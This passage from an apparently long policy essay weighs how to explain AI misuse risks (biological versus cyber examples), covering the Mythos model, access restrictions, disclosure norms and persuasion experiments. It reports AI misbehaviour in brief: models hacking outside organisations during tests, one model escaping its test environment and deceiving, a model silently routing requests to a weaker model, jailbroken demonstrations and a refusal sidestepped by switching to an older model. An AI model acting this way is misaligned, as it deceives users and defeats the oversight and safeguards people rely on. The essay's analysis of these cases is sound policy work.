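Policy focused on misuse nonetheless. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The federal tests that officials completed soon afterwards still measure whether a model can hack, not whether it will do so unasked. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the June order as part of a wider shift from AI safety, such as giving systems human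 values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

### Who controls access, and who does the repairs

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that trying to keep strong models away from bad actors gives a few companies and agencies control over a technology that everyone will need, and draws money and attention away from repairing weak systems.

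In its first days, Fable silently passed certain requests to a weaker model when somebody appeared to be using its answers to train a rival. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on June 11. The ban on foreign users then showed other countries that Washington could cut them off at any time, which might push them towards Chinese models. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so the public could not easily tell whether the Fable order was a security measure, a punishment or both.

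Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but the process that followed was less transparent. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be going only to a small set of American companies at the government's request, and described the voluntary system as licensing in practice. In August, Forlini (2026) reported that only selected companies would see the rules for vetting models. The rules were still unpublished in October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the rules covered.

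According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the rules leave out open models altogether. That might fit the defense of open models in Stimson's article, but it means the system does not vet the models that attackers can most easily get.

Good evidence supports the complaint about repairs. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, so that figure makes the response look slower than it was. But several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Meanwhile, the administration was proposing to cut $700 million from the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency.

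IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* adds that Glasswing seemed to leave out makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell. Their products run power grids and water plants, where a cyberattack would be most likely to kill people. In one survey of organisations with this kind of equipment, only 15% installed patches at least once a month.

Still, restricting access can also help people repair systems. Glasswing's partners could fix flaws before attackers had the model because Anthropic had kept it from everybody else, and the Stimson article concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. The value of the restriction depends on how long it lasts. Estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones range from four to nine months, a short time for a water company that patches its equipment every quarter.

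Using biology as the standard example also concentrates power, since filters and identity checks favour large, well-known laboratories. But governments have a conflict of interest over cyber abilities that is harder to find in biology. The American government has a formal process for deciding whether to keep a software flaw secret for its own use. Under the June order, its agencies can get a new model before other defenders do, and they may want to keep some of the flaws they find with it secret.

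### Does it make AI risk sound like an ordinary cost?

The harm from cyberattacks can be measured in money. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it put the cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, and one of the government's first steps was to summon bankers. People are used to paying for such losses through insurance, security staff and higher prices, so if cyberattacks are the only example they hear, they might conclude that AI misuse is one more business expense.

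CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* comes close to recommending that view. It says the urgent problem is that AI makes existing crimes faster, cheaper and easier, which it calls "far more mundane" than attacks by autonomous machines. One security company counted 89% more attacks by AI-using adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but most relied on familiar methods. The paper recommends fast software patching, better control of logins and networks that limit how far a break-in can spread, and it advises policymakers against building policy around speculative worst cases. That advice is sensible for cybercrime, but applying it to all AI misuse would exclude engineered pandemics, whose expected harm comes almost entirely from a rare worst case.

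Measuring a danger in dollars doesn't necessarily make it look small. Righetti values a life at $8.75 million, so the $500 billion lost to cybercrime each year is equivalent to about 57,000 deaths, four times the 14,000 expected deaths in his scenario with AI coaching. But much of that cybercrime has nothing to do with AI, and unlike an epidemic, it causes fairly steady losses that companies can plan for.

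The events of 2026 are mixed evidence. Officials treated Mythos as more than an ordinary security problem. An administration hostile to regulation considered approving models the way drugs are approved, then forced a product off the market over one report. Yet the June order relies mostly on the usual remedies of patches, more security specialists and prosecution of hackers. The example made AI seem alarming enough to justify emergency action, but it led officials to plan for little beyond better cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have studied whether members of the public who hear a cyber example worry less about other dangers from AI.

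### Does publicity attract hackers?

Talking about AI-assisted hacking is an attention hazard only if it alerts someone who had not noticed the possibility, and most hackers already have. Before Anthropic announced Mythos, a group that probably worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to automate most of an espionage campaign, and another attacker, apparently working alone, had used AI to break into nine Mexican government organisations. Money also motivates hackers more than any speech does. According to IAPS, people who find a critical flaw in open-source software can usually earn more by selling it to brokers, criminals or governments than by reporting it.

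As in the earlier worked example, the important figure is the percentage by which publicity increases serious attempts. If thousands of people are already attacking networks with AI, one more attacker drawn in by publicity hardly changes the total.

There was no obvious rush of new attackers in the months after April. In July, Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House and now runs an alliance of security companies, told CyberScoop that its members saw AI making attacks faster and slightly bigger. But they had not seen the flood that analysts had predicted. British officials reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November, but capable models were much easier to get by then, so publicity may not have been the cause.

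Publishing the details of a flaw is far more dangerous than repeating the general idea. Attackers now start scanning for vulnerable machines within minutes of an announcement, according to CSIS. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026, by a count that IAPS cites. In Bostrom's terms, such details are a data hazard. Anthropic took this into account when it announced Mythos, publishing only a cryptographic hash for many flaws that still had no patch. The hash is a kind of digital fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it had found without revealing it now.

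Publicity might have more influence on governments and rival AI companies, which learned from the announcement that such a model was possible. But they were already moving in the same direction. By May 5, less than a month after the announcement, Axios had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's abilities, and OpenAI could hardly have developed it from scratch in that time.

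## How can the danger be explained without promoting one attack?

Someone who wants to warn legislators or the public about AI misuse has at least five options:

- Keep the biological example but leave out detail. The speaker says that AI might help someone start an epidemic, and names no germ, method or target.
- Lead with a cyberattack, such as the one on a hospital group.
- Give several examples of different sizes, perhaps a fraud, a bomb plot, an attack on a power company and an epidemic.
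- Describe the type of harm without a story, for instance by saying that AI could give untrained people abilities that only specialists have now.
- Lead with the defence. The speaker asks for a law that makes DNA sellers check their customers, and mentions the threat only to explain why.

Four tests help in choosing how to explain the danger: whether an explanation is accurate, whether it persuades people, how likely it is to prompt an attacker, and what it leads defenders to prepare for. Researchers have run experiments on persuasion. The evidence on whether explanations prompt attackers is indirect, and comes from professions that handle dangerous information and from research on how journalists report suicide.

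### Why computer security publishes and biosecurity holds back

Kendall Hoyt wrote in Slate that defensive research in both biosecurity and cybersecurity often exposes weaknesses that an attacker could use. The two professions treat such discoveries very differently.

Kaufman, who worked in software and then for about a year in biosecurity, compares the two fields' cultures in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023). Computer security researchers try to break new systems, publish tools that find flaws automatically, and explain in detail how they found a flaw so that others can find similar ones. They may wait around 90 days before disclosing a flaw to give the company time to fix it. Kaufman thinks these habits have done a lot of good in computing but would be bad in biosecurity.

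The difference between software and biology comes from how easily people can respond to a known weakness. A software company can repair its product, and is under pressure to do so quickly if the weakness is going to be published. Other programmers learn to avoid the mistake, and users have fairly cheap ways to protect themselves. But no company is responsible for fixing weaknesses in the human body, and fixes are slow and expensive when they exist at all.

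Kaufman asks programmers to imagine a world where computer security never developed as a field, and where driverless cars and robot surgeons run on old software that nobody remembers how to maintain. That world survives only because the people who could attack it prefer to do other things. Publishing every software flaw in that world would be a disaster, and Kaufman thinks biology is in a similar position.

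Under formal rules in computer security, researchers publish flaws after a delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a company 90 days to fix each one. If the company meets the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long used a 45-day limit, whether or not a fix exists. In 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces within a week that it has reported a flaw. The announcement names the product but leaves out technical details, so it alerts users to the problem while giving attackers very little information.

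Biology has no standard disclosure deadline, and biologists disagree about withholding dangerous details. In 2003 the editors of leading journals agreed that they might sometimes have to change or reject a paper because it could cause harm. In 2011 an American advisory panel asked two journals to leave details out of studies on bird flu. It approved revised versions a few months later, and both papers appeared in 2012 with their methods included. Kaufman notes that many biologists are even more open than programmers, because their habits formed when the main threat was natural disease rather than people who could misuse published research.

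When the weakness is in a chatbot's safeguards, however, its developer can change a filter fairly quickly. A researcher who gets a dangerous answer can therefore report it privately, set a deadline for a fix, and later describe the failure publicly without including the answer. Researchers did something similar after finding a weakness in the software that DNA sellers use to screen orders. They worked with the industry on a repair before publishing their study in Science in 2025, and they restricted access to the most sensitive data. This approach doesn't work for open models, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

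### What CivAI and The New York Times withheld

CivAI chooses examples to suit its audience and keeps its biological demonstration private. At an event for legislative staff in California, it simulated fraudulent emails and compromising fake images, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* reports that CivAI showed officials there the biological demonstration, an app that seemed to get detailed weapon instructions out of popular AI models.

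But CivAI also showed the demonstration to journalists, so its message became public. TIME and Gross (2025), in *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats*, named a germ involved. Gross reported CivAI's estimate that the number of people able to recreate a virus of this kind had risen from 30,000 in 2022 to 200,000, and could reach 1.5 million in 2028. Another expert told Gross that an ambitious high school student with some of the right tools could now do work that once took a doctorate.

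If al-Zawahiri's memo is a guide, the claim that an attack is easy is the part of a warning most likely to interest an attacker. That claim is also doubtful, since very few novices finished the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial. Leaving out the instructions is probably not enough if the speaker still exaggerates how easy they are to follow.

The New York Times faced a similar choice in April 2026, with a much larger audience. Scientists had given the newspaper more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots gave advice about biological weapons. In *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a model, described one of them. He asked the newspaper to leave out the name of the germ and other specifics, for fear of inspiring an attack. He also declined to name the chatbot, because he had signed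 a confidentiality agreement with its maker. Withholding the chatbot's name did nothing for public safety and kept readers from knowing which product had failed.

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, held back some conversations he considered too dangerous to share. According to the Times, Esvelt had prepared the test tubes for the 2023 White House briefing. He and other scientists worried that articles like the one in the Times could give attackers a road map, but hoped that public scrutiny would push companies to make their products safer.

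The Times left out the technical steps but published some of the chatbots' general ideas about targets and methods. In Bostrom's terms, it avoided most of the data hazard and accepted some idea hazard. This is a reasonable compromise if the worry is amateurs, who can do little with a general idea. It is less reassuring about experts, who may get more from an idea than from the name of a germ they already know. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons specialist who read the transcripts, said that the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan.

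Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, who works on safety at Anthropic, said there was an "enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. Google said its newest models no longer answered the more serious questions. Outside experts were divided. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could build a virus but worried about experienced people using AI.

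Esvelt told the reporters that Anthropic had changed its filters so that Claude would refuse to discuss a particular threat to agriculture. When they tested this, Claude did refuse, but it offered to switch them to an older version, which answered in detail. Anthropic said the switch was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. The test showed readers that a safeguard had a gap, and computer security researchers publish findings of this sort to get such gaps fixed.

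Other writers soon drew on the article. In August, *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) used it to introduce an analysis of smaller attacks with toxins. An editor's choice of what to print therefore also influences what other people repeat.

### Which messages persuade people?

No published experiment appears to compare a biological example of AI misuse with a cyber one. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) came closest in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times.

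Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would lead ordinary people to sign a petition or contact a politician. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest people, and those about existential risk did worst. An official who already works on biodefence might respond quite differently.

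A larger experiment suggests why the virus story is persuasive. In a study led by Tabi Ward, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, a fake video or a harmful chatbot. Half of the stories followed one victim, and the other half gave statistics. All the stories raised concern, but the study found that those about one victim raised it significantly more, because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story involved a nerve agent designed by AI and was the only one not taken from real news.

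The vivid character in Ward's stories was the victim, while most versions of the virus story focus on the attacker and his chatbot, so Ward's stories support the use of an imaginary attack less than they seem to. A speaker could instead describe a nurse in the third week of an outbreak. That would probably keep much of the emotional effect without giving an angry loner someone to identify with, though nobody has tested it.

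Frightening people may also be a poor way to win support for a policy. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment in which 1,200 Americans read a fearful, hopeful or mixed article about AI risk, or were in a control group. The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, but the hopeful one increased support for regulation the most, partly because its readers became more confident that regulation would work.

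Real events can persuade people when warnings do not. In summer 2026, the research firm Engagious tested scripts on groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to show their reactions. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which did not convince conservatives. The second replaced these warnings with a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. The participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident, then found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

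That is encouraging for anyone who wants to lead with a computer example, although the incident involved loss of control, not misuse. The evidence is also weak, because Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds and did not publish the number of participants. The most useful result for speakers may be that first-round participants supported six specific policies, including government testing of models and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

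*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, a casual poll by the research group AI Impacts, also found that expert opinion was a weak argument. Arguments about people misusing AI and about catastrophic tools raised estimates of the risk to humanity the most, but the changes were small. About 65% of people gave the same estimate before and after reading an argument, and people rated a control argument, about AI making music, as more compelling than most of the real ones.

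Critics of the virus story also fear that it distracts people from other dangers. *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (University of Zurich, 2025) describes an experiment in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed different accounts of AI to more than 10,000 people. Accounts of catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and disinformation. A frightening example may therefore add to the public's worries without displacing any. But companies and agencies have limited budgets and testing teams, so the example could still crowd out their other work.

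### What guidelines on reporting suicide can teach

Health bodies have spent decades studying whether careful reporting of suicides reduces imitation. The World Health Organization advises journalists to leave out how or where a suicide took place, to avoid sensational headlines and to tell readers where they can get help.

The best-known test of such advice took place in Vienna. Suicides and suicide attempts on the city's subway rose in the mid-1980s, amid dramatic newspaper coverage. In 1987 Austrian specialists gave journalists guidelines, and the newspapers toned down their reports or stopped running them. Subway suicides and attempts fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of that year and stayed low. The numbers were small and the study had no comparison city, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such an abrupt and lasting fall.

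In a 2020 BMJ review, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled later research. They found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When reports mentioned the method, suicides by that method rose by about 30%. General reporting about suicide had no clear effect.

These findings on suicide reporting support leaving out the method, and they suggest that journalists can reduce imitation without avoiding the subject. They are weak evidence about how many people a virus story might influence. The reports concerned real deaths, and many readers were already at risk and could have acted the same day. Someone who reads about an imaginary virus attack would need rare skills and months of work to copy it. Researchers can also count suicides before and after a change in reporting, but there have been too few biological attacks for a similar test.

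Campaigns such as No Notoriety ask news organisations to limit their use of mass shooters' names and photographs, though nobody appears to have shown that this reduces the number of shootings. When the terrorist is imaginary, there is no name to withhold, so the nearest equivalent is to avoid making him the main character.

### How the five options compare

Nobody has tested the five options against one another, so the table gives judgements based on this indirect evidence.

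| Option | Accuracy | Persuasiveness | Risk of prompting an attacker | What defenders prepare for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology without detail | Good on the worst case, poor on typical misuse | Probably high | Probably small, but with the gravest consequences | Epidemics, perhaps at the expense of other attacks |
| Cyberattack | Good on typical misuse, poor on the worst case | Probably high if the incident is real | Very small | Break-ins and software flaws |
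| Several examples | Best overall | Unknown | Lower, because no method stands out | The widest range |
| Type of harm, no story | Good but vague | Probably low | Lowest | Unclear |
| Defence first | Depends on the explanation | Good for specific policies | Low, and may deter | The danger that the defence addresses |

A speaker who keeps the biological example can make it more accurate by describing a different attacker. Anthropic's five cases of working scientists, for example, don't suggest to an untrained person that he could do the same. The cases are also real, which seems to matter to audiences, but news coverage can overstate them. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) put "weapons" in its headline, although Anthropic had not said that the scientists intended harm. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, drew attention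 to the lack of legal safeguards, which gives readers something to ask for.

Congress has tried using several examples. In April 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security announced in *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* that researchers had shown members AI models without their safeguards, behind closed doors. The models helped with building a bomb, planning a terrorist attack and launching a cyberattack, according to Nickel's *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*. The audience could write laws, and the range of examples made it harder to conclude that one filter or one agency would solve the problem. But if listeners remember only the most frightening example, a list that includes an epidemic may have much the same effect as the virus story alone.

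Describing a type of harm without a specific scenario gives attackers the least help, but it also gives defenders little to work with, since they need a scenario to design tests and estimate risk. This approach works better in a law that has to cover dangers nobody has thought of yet than in a speech.

Leading with a defence fits the evidence that people will support specific policies without first being frightened. The June 2026 letter on DNA screening took this approach, but journalists decide how to report such statements, and *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* (Williams, 2026) led with the weapon instead of the screening. A RAND report from August received calmer coverage. According to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), the report set out nine measures against a "potentially catastrophic yet manageable" risk and treated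 preparation for outbreaks as a form of deterrence. An attacker who expects doctors to detect and contain a virus quickly has less reason to choose one. Bostrom's warning that defences can draw attention to a weapon still applies, but deterrence is more likely if attackers can see that the defences work.

This approach is also harder to use for expensive defences. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post about secrecy among biosecurity specialists in the effective altruism movement, calculates that powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion and last about five years. No government will spend that much without asking which threat ordinary masks would not stop, and the specialists may be unwilling to answer in public. The post quotes an adviser who says such unexplained requests are already making outsiders suspicious. It suggests written guidance on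 what is safe to discuss, a trusted person whom newcomers can ask, and a closed forum where specialists can check one another's reasoning. DNA screening is much easier to argue for in public because it costs little and can be explained without describing an attack.
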